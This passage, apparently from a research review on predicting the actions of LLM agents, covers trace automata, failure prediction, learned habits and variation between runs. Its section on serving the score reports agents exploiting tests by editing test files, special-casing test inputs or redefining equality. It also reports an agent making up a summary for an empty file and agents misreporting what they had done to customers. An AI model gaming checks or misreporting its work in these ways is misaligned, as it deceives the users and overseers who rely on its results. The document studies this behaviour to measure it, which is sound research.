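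Agents failed more often on steps that the model rated as harder when those steps involved orienting, deciding or extracting. The ratings predicted failure less well for finding, computing and verifying. Agents rarely failed at computing, which took people the longest, but often failed to find the right button. They were consistently poor at verifying. For example, one agent filled a column with a lookup formula and did not notice that it had returned an error.

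Orienting took people almost no time because they had memorised the method and seldom had to work out what came next, whereas the agents lost track of the task after many steps or could not recover from an error. The results come from only 18 tasks and agents from 2025, so the exact pattern may not last. Still, they suggest that an analyst can use human difficulty to predict where agents fail on some types of step, but needs data from agents for others.

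### Building an automaton from traces

A forecaster can also ignore the task description and learn from what agents did before. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn a collection of traces into a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. The method works as follows:

1. Label each message in a trace with an activity, such as "search" or "edit". In the traces of a coding agent called SWE-agent, this reduced 175 different commands to seven categories.
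2. Build a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a run has its own state. Two runs that both start search-edit-test share those states, then split if one submits its work and the other edits again.
3. Merge all states reached by the same activity. The state after the first edit and the state after the second become one, and edit-test-edit becomes a loop.
4. Remove any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.
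5. Count how often each activity follows each state, and convert the counts into probabilities.

The formula for the last step is

P(a | q) = [C(q, a) + 1] / [Σ_b C(q, b) + |A|]

C(q, a) is the number of times activity a followed state q, the sum covers all activities b, and |A| is the number of different activities. Adding 1 to each count keeps the probability of an activity above zero even if it never followed q.

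Suppose a coding agent has four activities: search, edit, test and submit. In its traces, it submitted after a test 10 times and went back to editing 6 times. After the next test, the forecast probabilities are 11/20 (55%) for submitting, 35% for editing, and 5% each for searching and testing again.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve datasets covering coding, websites, desktops, phones and customer service. The automata had 7 to 43 states. The method always produces one state per activity plus a starting state, and the datasets had 6 to 42 activities, so this small size is not a finding about agents. Knowing the previous activity reduced uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy, by 51% to 68%, which is a more informative result.

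The table shows cross-entropy in bits per step, for SWE-agent and for the average of five datasets.

| Information used in the forecast | SWE-agent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How common each activity is | 2.85 | 2.44 |
| The previous activity (the automaton) | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| The automaton and a longer history | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing one previous activity. The automaton keeps no other history, so it gives the same forecast after an agent's first failed test as after its tenth. This is why a longer history improves the forecast further.

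Some of this accuracy has little to do with an agent's choices. A harness normally returns a tool's output after each call, and some datasets count that output as a separate activity. Predicting that output will follow a call therefore lowers the cross-entropy, even though the agent does not choose that step.

The labels are also coarse. In the delivery-date example, the automaton might predict that the agent will edit something after reading a file, but not which file or which line. Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, has only seven activities, such as clicking and typing, so a correct prediction of "click" does not identify the link. Mind2Web also contains demonstrations of how to do each task rather than agents' own attempts, so it provides little evidence about what agents do.

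### Language models as forecasters

Cho and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to predict the next activity in other agents' traces. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, it was right 27.6% of the time given only the trace so far. Adding typical workflows from successful runs, a method called Agent Workflow Memory, raised this to 52.9%. Adding the automaton's probabilities and 15 likely continuations raised it to 65.1%. When the prompt contained the whole automaton instead, accuracy was 52.2%.

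The researchers used those same shop tasks to choose the best format, so results on the other datasets are a fairer test. The table shows the percentage of next activities that GPT-4.1-mini predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Type of task | With workflows | With the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Coding | 74.7 | 100.0 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| WebArena | Web | 65.5 | 81.2 |
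| OSWorld | Desktop | 55.0 | 70.7 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 28.5 | 45.6 |

The perfect score on SWE-smith is hard to reconcile with the automaton's cross-entropy of 0.64 bits per step on the same dataset, which implies that the next activity was often uncertain. The 300 steps in this test may have been unusually easy. The smaller gain on SWE-agent is a more cautious estimate of how much the automaton helps on coding tasks.

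It is also unclear how much the language model contributes once it has the automaton. On the telecom tasks, the automaton alone reached 61.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini using the automaton reached 45.6%. The two evaluations used different sets of steps, but the gap is a reason to check whether choosing the most frequent next activity does better than the language model. A newer language model might make much better forecasts, as GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2025.

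Outside computer work, *Jev with Foresight* (2026) used a language model to predict another vehicle's next action in a driving simulator. The model was correct in three out of four decisions. Vehicles have few possible actions and often repeat them, so this score would be easier to interpret alongside the score for always predicting the most common action.

Developers can also use forecasts to help the agent. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, trained a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the prediction before acting and could then choose a different action. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

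| Prediction shown to the agent | ScienceWorld (text-based experiments) | WebArena-Lite (web tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| Next observation only | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| Up to the next subgoal | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Whole remaining run | 65.6 | 71.1 |

Looking ahead to the subgoal helped most, although the differences were small on the web tasks. These figures measure how much the predictions helped rather than how often they were right. A useful warning can turn out to be wrong because the agent changes course and avoids the predicted failure.

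### Predicting failure

Traces contain information about an agent's skill that a task description lacks, so a forecaster can use them to predict success or failure. Cho and colleagues measured how often each run visited each state of the automaton, how many errors occurred there and how surprising the run's transitions were. They trained a classifier to predict failure from these measurements.

The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.94 on the telecom tasks, 0.90 on WebArena, 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.77 on OSWorld. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as a run's length and its mix of activities alone gave 0.72, so the automaton added about 0.08.

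Several models attempted the same telecom tasks, and the researchers shuffled the traces before setting some aside for testing. Runs of the same task could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Part of the 0.94 score may come from the classifier recognising hard tasks by the tools they require, so the score could be lower on tasks it has not seen.

Stopping failing runs early would save time and money. Cho and colleagues tested a simple monitor that looks for runs cycling through the same few states. On SWE-agent, it flagged runs after 32% of their length on average, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. The AUROC of 0.66 about a quarter of the way through is better evidence that partial traces are useful. It is above chance, but too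 low to stop runs automatically without also stopping many that would have succeeded.

### Does the harness or the model shape behaviour?

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the customer-service traces by doing identical tasks. One automaton built from all their traces replayed every run perfectly. Cho and colleagues read this as evidence that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

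The four models used nearly the same set of transitions. The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the pooled automaton already included transitions from each model. In a stricter test, an automaton built from one model's transitions reproduced, on average, 96.2% of the other models' steps on the airline tasks, 97.2% on the shop tasks and 99.0% on the telecom tasks.

However, replay checks only whether a transition is possible. Suppose one model submits its work after 95% of its tests and edits again after the other 5%, while another model does the reverse. Each would replay perfectly on the other's automaton. But a forecaster who used the first model's probabilities to predict the second would have an average surprise of 4.1 bits at that point, compared with 0.3 bits using the second model's own probabilities and 1 bit assuming even odds.

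Cho and colleagues note that the models differ in their transition probabilities. Those probabilities are most of what a forecaster has to predict. The differences also affected failure prediction. A classifier trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.88, which fell to 0.79 when the training data came from a different model.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of models under a single harness. They took 500 recorded runs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and calculated the probability that each of 100 open-weight models assigns to every recorded action. Two models are close on the resulting map if they assign high probability to the same actions in the same situations. The method does not require running the models on the task.

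Models close together on the map also behaved alike when the researchers ran them. On one task, Gemma 4 31B and ten other models succeeded. Four of Gemma's five nearest neighbours on the map took the same short route as it did, but three of the five models closest to it in size took longer ones. All the models had the same harness and task, so the different routes must come from the models or from chance, and the pattern held across many tasks.

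The map also helped predict the success of a model left out of the data. In ALFWorld, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for a prediction based on model size. But on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, model size was the better predictor (0.64 versus 0.56).

The two studies are consistent if the harness and task determine which steps are possible, and the model strongly influences how often it takes each one. Neither result shows whether the harness or the model matters more. The customer-service comparison changed the model but kept the harness fixed, so it can't measure the harness's effect. To compare their effects, researchers would have to change each separately and measure how much the transition probabilities change. Fujikawa and colleagues found that adding components to the harness, such as a planning step, shifts a model's position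 on the map in a roughly predictable way.

### Forecasts from the task and forecasts from traces

The methods need different information and fail in different places.

| | Derived from the task | Learned from traces |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A description of the goal, tools and constraints | Often hundreds of runs |
| A new task with the same tools | The analyst works out its subgoals | Common patterns may carry over |
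| New tools | The analyst updates the possible actions | Forecaster needs new traces |
| What it explains | Why one step has to come before another | How often agents take each step, including loops and mistakes |

On SWE-agent, a few hundred traces captured nearly all the common transitions, although rare commands kept appearing until about 1,200 traces. An automaton built from one dataset worked poorly on another, replaying at most 51% of the steps. Much of that drop comes from differences in tools and labels, but a forecaster who moves from coding to customer-service tasks would face the same problem.

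In the delivery-date example, traces from other bugs would show how often an agent runs the failing test first. The analyst could say only that this step is prudent. If the developer removed the test command from the harness, the analyst would immediately stop predicting the testing steps, while the automaton would keep predicting them until someone collected new runs.

No study seems to have compared the two kinds of forecast on the same agents yet. Cho and colleagues compared their automaton with nine other methods that all learn from traces. Abhyankar and colleagues have human paths for 369 tasks but did not use them to predict the next action.

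OSWorld would suit the comparison because it has both human paths and agents' traces. Researchers could label the human steps with the automaton's activities, hold out whole tasks, and score both forecasts by cross-entropy. They would need a rule for what the task-based forecast predicts once an agent leaves the human path. They could also test a combined forecast that takes the remaining subgoals from the task and the probability of each action from the traces. That would show whether a task analysis helps an analyst who already has hundreds of traces.

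### The right result by the wrong procedure

Many benchmarks check only the final state, so a run can succeed even if the agent didn't follow the expected steps. A coding agent, for example, can make a test pass by exploiting the test without fixing the bug.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reached the right result improperly. They used τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, following written rules about matters such as refunds and cancellations. The benchmark mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Cao and colleagues also required a run to pass six other checks:

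- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- It described those rules correctly.
- It did what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Another language model, GPT-5, judged these points from the full transcript. The table shows success rates before and after adding the checks.

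| Agent's model | Shop | Shop, with checks | Airline | Airline, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes included at least one violation, depending on the model and type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking under the benchmark's own scoring, but lower once the checks were applied.

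Some of these violations would not make a forecast of the agent's steps wrong. For example, an agent can cancel the right booking at the right time and then misquote the refund. Among GPT-5's violations in successful airline runs, 35% were actions that broke the rules and 19% were mismatches between what the agent said and what it did, both of which depart from the expected procedure. Another 30% were incorrect statements about the rules, which could occur even when every tool call matched the forecast.

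The researchers checked all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as improper successes and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but the check does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have made its figures look better than those of the other two models.

The expected procedure can also be incomplete. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of helping the customer, so an agent could depart from the listed actions without doing anything wrong. In a few other runs, the simulated customer confirmed a request and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent therefore could not carry out the action, but the benchmark still counted the run as a success.

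## Learned habits that replace the rational procedure

A forecast can fail even when the task analysis is correct and the agent can follow it, because the agent learned a different habit in training. Such a habit, called a learned heuristic, was useful in training, and the agent applies it whether or not the current task calls for it. The agent that took detours to a useless key may have had one.

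Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They then usually give it tasks and use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations. Neither process records why an action worked. A coding agent that learned to run the tests after every edit may therefore run them all after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, even though no test can detect that mistake.

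An analyst who knows how developers trained a model can predict some of these habits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains how, using three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the procedure that approximates this solution, and the implementation level covers the brain or network that carries it out. Forecasting from task structure is a computational-level method, and the paper applies the same method to the training objective. Developers choose that objective, so they know exactly what it is even if they cannot interpret the resulting network.

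### Likely text and correct text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) treated next-word prediction as the task that language models had adapted to, and used this to predict that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. It also predicted that they would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer.

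The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the input is a coded message and the output is the decoded sentence. Only one sentence fits the code, so how common that sentence is should not matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect, and might be that the correct sentence fits nine times better than a wrong one. If both sentences are equally common, the correct one gets 90% of the probability. If the wrong sentence is 20 times more common, the odds become 9 to 20, and the correct one gets only 31%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models performed this calculation, not that they actually perform it.

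"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with less likely ones, and then shuffled the words to produce very unlikely sequences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences but only 13% of the least likely sequences, although the cipher was the same.

Common tasks were easier too. Online forums often hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and GPT-4 was much better at decoding it than a 2-place shift, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. When the shift was 12 places, GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". An analyst could have predicted that the wrong answer would be a fluent sentence, but could not have predicted which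 sentence it would be.

McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and claimed only that some cases would be harder than others. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It had almost no trouble with many rare tasks, scoring 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for first letters. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

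On the cipher, o1's accuracy still rose from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely, so the same habit can lead to a longer run instead of an error.

Much stronger models have replaced o1, and an agent that can run code could decode any of these messages with a short script. The habit matters most when an agent has to write out unusual text itself. If a programmer misspelled a function's name as "delivary_date", for instance, an agent might type "delivery_date" and cause an error.

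### Stating the right procedure and doing something else

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's written plan is a good guide to its next action. They used a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The agent was in a room with coloured buttons and had 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Each button's reward varied randomly around its average.

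A standard method for such problems, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button, and c sets how strongly UCB favours rarely pressed buttons. A button the agent has never pressed gets an unlimited bonus, so UCB tries every button before repeating any. An analyst using UCB would therefore predict that an agent with ten buttons will press each one once in its first ten presses.

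Schmied and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest had tried 40% of the ten buttons on average after 50 presses, and the two larger models had tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models usually settled on the best of the few buttons they had tried, which the researchers call greediness.

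The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When Schmied and colleagues gave it a history in which one button appeared many times, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if the rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. They suggest that the bias comes from pretraining on text, where continuing a repeated pattern is often a good way to predict the next word.

They then told the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the correct button in 87% of its calculations. But even when the calculation was right, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the one with the highest score overall only 21% of the time. This is known as the knowing-doing gap. A forecaster would have predicted the model's choices better by assuming greediness than by trusting its calculation.

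UCB is not always the right standard, however. With 20 buttons, it spends 20 of its 50 presses trying each button once, and the two larger models did better than it did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run and consider 50 presses long enough for ten buttons. Even so, an analyst should work out the best policy for the actual number of presses before calling a greedy choice a mistake.

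#### What further training changes

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models further on their own written reasoning. After this training, the smallest model tried more buttons. Its tendency to choose the most frequent button in its history fell from 70% to 35% when that button had appeared only a few times, but stayed strong when it had appeared many times. An extra reward for trying a new button raised the share of buttons the model tried from about 50% to 70%.

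The largest model also improved without any training when the researchers had it try every button first, performing almost as well as UCB. It could therefore use the information well, but did not collect it unless made to.

A model can score higher after training and still keep a habit. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit problems improved mainly by finding more sophisticated ways to exploit options that already looked good. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that making a model's output more random changes its visible behaviour but not its underlying strategy.

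#### Habit or inability?

A mismatch between words and actions can also come from a lack of ability. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not go with rarer or more novel choices. The models tried to act on the intention but were poor at judging which options would count as exploring. Their choices matched their intentions better once they had a tool that estimated uncertainty, an improvement that an analyst who blamed habit would not have predicted.

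A similar problem arises when an agent lacks information. An agent that restocks a shop may order too little after demand rises, either because it missed the change or because it noticed the change and failed to act. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates these cases by comparing the agent with an ideal decision-maker that has only the information the agent has. A comparison with an all-knowing decision-maker would combine the two failures in one number.

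Newer models still have some of these problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes models that hold useful information about a game but do not use it reliably when choosing an action. GPT-5.4 mini largely avoided this problem in games with two actions, but not in games with three.

### Retrieving a familiar solution

Training text contains worked answers to famous puzzles and games, and a model may reproduce one without checking that it fits the task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can give answers that would be correct in games from their training data but are wrong for the current board.

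Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, uses this idea to explain why language models and people play strategic games differently. Behavioural economists often describe a person's choice as the standard game-theory solution plus a correction, δ, which Teo attributes to limits on human computation:

y_human = y_strategic + δ

y_LLM = y_strategic

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30%. Those rejections are part of δ. Teo argues that a language model finds the textbook solution in its training data, so the limits that affect people do not affect its answer. In a game with no published solution, the model has to work one out. Teo predicts that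 it will make its own errors, which will depend on the familiar games the new one resembles.

Teo proposes four tests to distinguish human deviations from those of a model.

| Test | What researchers would measure | Prediction or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | Whether deviations vary with features such as the stakes or a named opponent | A statistically significant relationship (p < 0.05) |
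| Distributional asymmetry | Whether deviations lean in the direction a theory predicts | Skewness above 0.5 in that direction |
| Path-dependence | Whether a player's last move affects the next one, after accounting for the state of the game | Present in people, absent in models |
| Paraphrase-robustness | Whether deviations stay the same across at least five wordings of the game | Stable in people (variation below 0.2), unstable in models that retrieve answers |

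Teo published these tests before collecting any data, so the results can prove the theory wrong. The earlier studies Teo reviews already fit the theory poorly. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard solution is to defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, further from that solution than people, who cooperated 37% of the time. It also gave away more than people do in the dictator game, where the standard solution is to give nothing.

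The models might still be retrieving a familiar answer, such as the common lesson that cooperation is good. To make a forecast, an analyst would have to know which of several such answers the model will retrieve. Teo also accepts that reasoning models do compute, and expects their deviations to depend on how much computation and context they have.

An analyst could check for retrieval more directly by keeping a game's familiar story and changing the payoffs so that a different action is best. The agent should then change its choice if it is working out the answer, but not if it is retrieving it.

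### Serving the score and not the task

An agent can also follow a rational procedure for a goal the user did not set. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. The one-off version changes the expected answer in one test, so the test might check for 3 when the function should return 2. The conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

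The agents could read and edit the tests, but the instructions told them not to change the tests and to stop if they found a flaw. No honest solution could pass, so every pass meant that the agent had exploited the tests. Some agents edited the test files. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

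The table shows how often GPT-5 did this. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects, and LiveCodeBench of shorter programming problems.

| Tasks | Condition | Exploited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Option to hand the task to a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
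| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

#### A forecast with the other goal

If an analyst assumes that the agent's goal is to follow the specification, the rational procedure is to find the contradiction, report it and stop. That forecast was wrong for most of GPT-5's runs on the one-off SWE-bench tasks. If the analyst instead assumes that the goal is to pass the tests, the same kind of analysis predicts exploitation, because correct code cannot pass and any successful run must change the tests or get around them.

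This second forecast also predicts the effects of changing the harness. An agent that cannot see the tests cannot tailor its code to them, and hiding the tests did reduce exploitation to almost zero. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but leaves the other methods available. As expected, this worked best on models that mostly edited the tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. The method of prediction was sound, and the first forecast failed because the analyst chose the wrong goal.

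But the goal "pass the tests" does not explain every result either. An agent with only that goal would ignore the option to hand the task to a person, since this does not produce a pass, and stricter wording would not reduce its exploitation from 92% to 1%. GPT-5's behaviour depended on both the tests and the instructions, and small changes to the prompt shifted the balance between them.

#### The effect of training

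*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigates the source of this behaviour in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, the agent had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary for the empty file.

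One study compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and one given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The trained version exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Developers had used many coding tasks in this training, so we would expect this pattern from a learned habit. Some of the increase may instead come from greater ability, because the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to cheat.

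Exploitation remains a problem in newer agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long coding tasks with visible tests and hidden ones that combined the same features. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure exploitation, although ordinary bugs could account for part of it.

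*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports experiments with ImpossibleBench tasks in which every agent's instructions banned special treatment of test inputs. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Of 68 single agents that read one extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 broke it. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

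Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This difference is large enough that an analyst cannot safely apply one model's rate of exploitation to another, or assume that a rate will stay the same if the wording changes.

### Are these agents irrational?

Researchers disagree about how to describe an agent that keeps pressing the same button for no reward or cheats on a test. One view is that its behaviour is rational relative to its training environment, because exploiting tests is a good policy when passing them earns rewards, and guessing a likely sentence is a good policy for predicting text. On this view, the agent appears irrational only because someone has given it a different task.

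The approach is useful because an analyst can study the training objective before observing the agent. As with goals and limits, though, the analyst must commit to the expected habit before seeing the behaviour. A habit could also be a leftover from imperfect training that never served a purpose.

*The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) compares explaining apparently irrational AI behaviour to studying an unfamiliar culture. A strange practice may have a good reason that the social scientist has missed, but they should not have to invent one. The paper recommends a pragmatic approach that allows several kinds of explanation, and argues that some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. Frequency bias is a plausible example. The description "it chooses the button that appears most often in the prompt" is short and predicts the behaviour well, and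 attributing a purpose to the agent would not improve the prediction.

A single failure does not justify a non-rational explanation. Ku and colleagues distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what the model does on a particular occasion). A poor answer may result from the wording of the question, so an analyst should try several wordings before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

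*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats rational choice as a practice that people learn and use where it seems appropriate. The theory is about people, whom it models as having something like a language model in their brains. A person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Listing options, comparing their consequences and choosing the best is one such pattern. Economists and managers follow it partly because their colleagues would criticise them if they didn't.

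Leibo and colleagues give the example of Hadza bow makers, who produce effective hunting bows by following a traditional procedure. In an earlier study, the makers did not know about some of the design trade-offs, and many explained their choices by saying that this was how the Hadza did it. Modelling them as solving an engineering problem would misdescribe how they work. Similarly, a language-model agent might plan carefully when its prompt resembles situations in which people plan, and act out of habit otherwise.

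Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theory because it needs no utility function. But almost any action could be the natural continuation of some pattern, so the theory predicts little until an analyst specifies which pattern the person will complete. For a language model, the probabilities of those patterns are encoded in billions of network weights, which are harder to write down than a goal.

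### Which explanations predict anything in advance?

The training-based approach has the best record so far. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the fact that models are trained to predict the next word, then confirmed them on a range of tasks. But they predicted only which cases would be harder, not what a model would do at each step. An analyst could use their results to lower the predicted accuracy on an unusual task, but would still need data to know by how much.

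Vaid also recorded a range of expected results before each experiment. He started from research on social norms, which suggests that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. As he predicted, agents copied a cheat far more often when the record labelled it "accepted" than when it was labelled rejected or overturned, or had no label.

This does not show whether the agents were following a norm or seeking a reward, because an "accepted" label indicates both what others do and what will succeed. Rejected cheats should be a better test, since an agent that wants acceptance has little reason to copy one. In one experiment, an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. That fits imitation better than reward-seeking. But, as Vaid notes, the record contained working code that passed a test no honest solution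 could pass, so some agents may have used the only method that seemed to work.

Models that don't assume rationality can predict an agent's behaviour well once someone has observed its habits. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a fixed propensity to choose each action predicted new game data better than a model of players with bounded rationality. The study covered only seven language models, but its result is another reason to compare forecasts with simple baselines.

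### Searching for a program that predicts play

A researcher can also avoid the question of rationality and let a computer search for whatever rule predicts best. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used existing data from 411 people and collected 90,000 moves from each of four language models. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, all with patterns a player could exploit.

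Their search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to improve their scores. It worked as follows:

1. Start with a simple program that takes the moves and reward from the last round and gives a probability for each possible next move.
2. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the program, using earlier programs and their scores as a guide.
3. Fit the new program's numerical settings to half the data and test its predictions on the other half, then swap the halves.
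4. Score the program on both accuracy and simplicity, then repeat the process with the most promising programs.

The researchers then chose the simplest program whose accuracy was close to the best. Its simplicity made it readable, unlike a neural network trained on the same moves.

On games held out from the search, the best programs predicted moves better than an established type of model from behavioural economics. They also matched or beat a neural network. All three did much better than the Nash equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third.

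The poor result for the equilibrium is weak evidence against rational prediction in general. Playing at random is the best defence against an opponent who is looking for patterns, but many of the bots followed fixed patterns, and the instructions told players that the bots' strategies would not change. A rational player should therefore have tried to learn those patterns. None of the comparison models assumed a player who learned them as well as possible.

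The programs for people and for language models had a similar structure. Each estimated how well different moves had worked and predicted the opponent's next move. The main difference was how much information about the opponent they tracked.

| Player | How its program predicts the opponent's next move |
|---|---|
| People and GPT-OSS-120B | From how often the opponent has played each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | From how often each move has followed the previous one |
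| GPT-5.1 | From a larger table of 27 entries |

This matches the results of the games, in which the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 found the simpler bots' patterns sooner than people did and won more often. Programs developed for one of these three models also predicted the other two well, but the program for people predicted each of the language models less well. Several programs, including the one for people, had a tendency to repeat the last move, which an analyst would not derive from the rules of the game.

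Although the search did not assume that players were rational, it produced programs that learn from rewards and respond to an opponent. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, because a program can predict moves accurately without working the way the player does. The method also needed tens of thousands of moves from a game with only three actions. An analyst would struggle to collect that much data on a coding agent, and could not use the method for a model that nobody has yet observed.

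## Variation between runs of the same task

Agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so even a forecaster who knew an agent's habits perfectly would make mistakes. A language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so the agent can soon take different actions in two runs from the same prompt.

### The best possible forecast

Suppose a coding agent is about to look for a function. It searches for the name with probability 0.7, lists the files in a folder with probability 0.2 and opens a file with probability 0.1. The best forecast is that it will search, and this is right 70% of the time. No forecast of this action can be right more often, however well the forecaster understands the agent.

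Cross-entropy has a similar limit. The lowest possible average surprise is the entropy of the agent's choice:

H = −Σ_a p(a) log₂ p(a)

This is 1.16 bits for the three actions above. Only a forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities can reach it. One who gives the search 90% and the other two actions 5% each picks the same action as most likely but has an average surprise of 1.40 bits.

Researchers can estimate the limit on a forecaster's accuracy by repeating runs and measuring how often two runs that have reached the same point take the same next action. This agreement rate is Σ_a p(a)², where p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. For three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%. The best possible accuracy always lies between the agreement rate and its square root, so a researcher who knew only the agreement rate could place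 the limit between 54% and 73%. A forecaster who is right 65% of the time could therefore improve by at most about 8 percentage points.

Prediction accuracy is much more limited for whole paths. If a forecaster is 95% accurate at each step and its errors are independent, it predicts a 20-step path exactly only 36% of the time.

### When steps depend on one another

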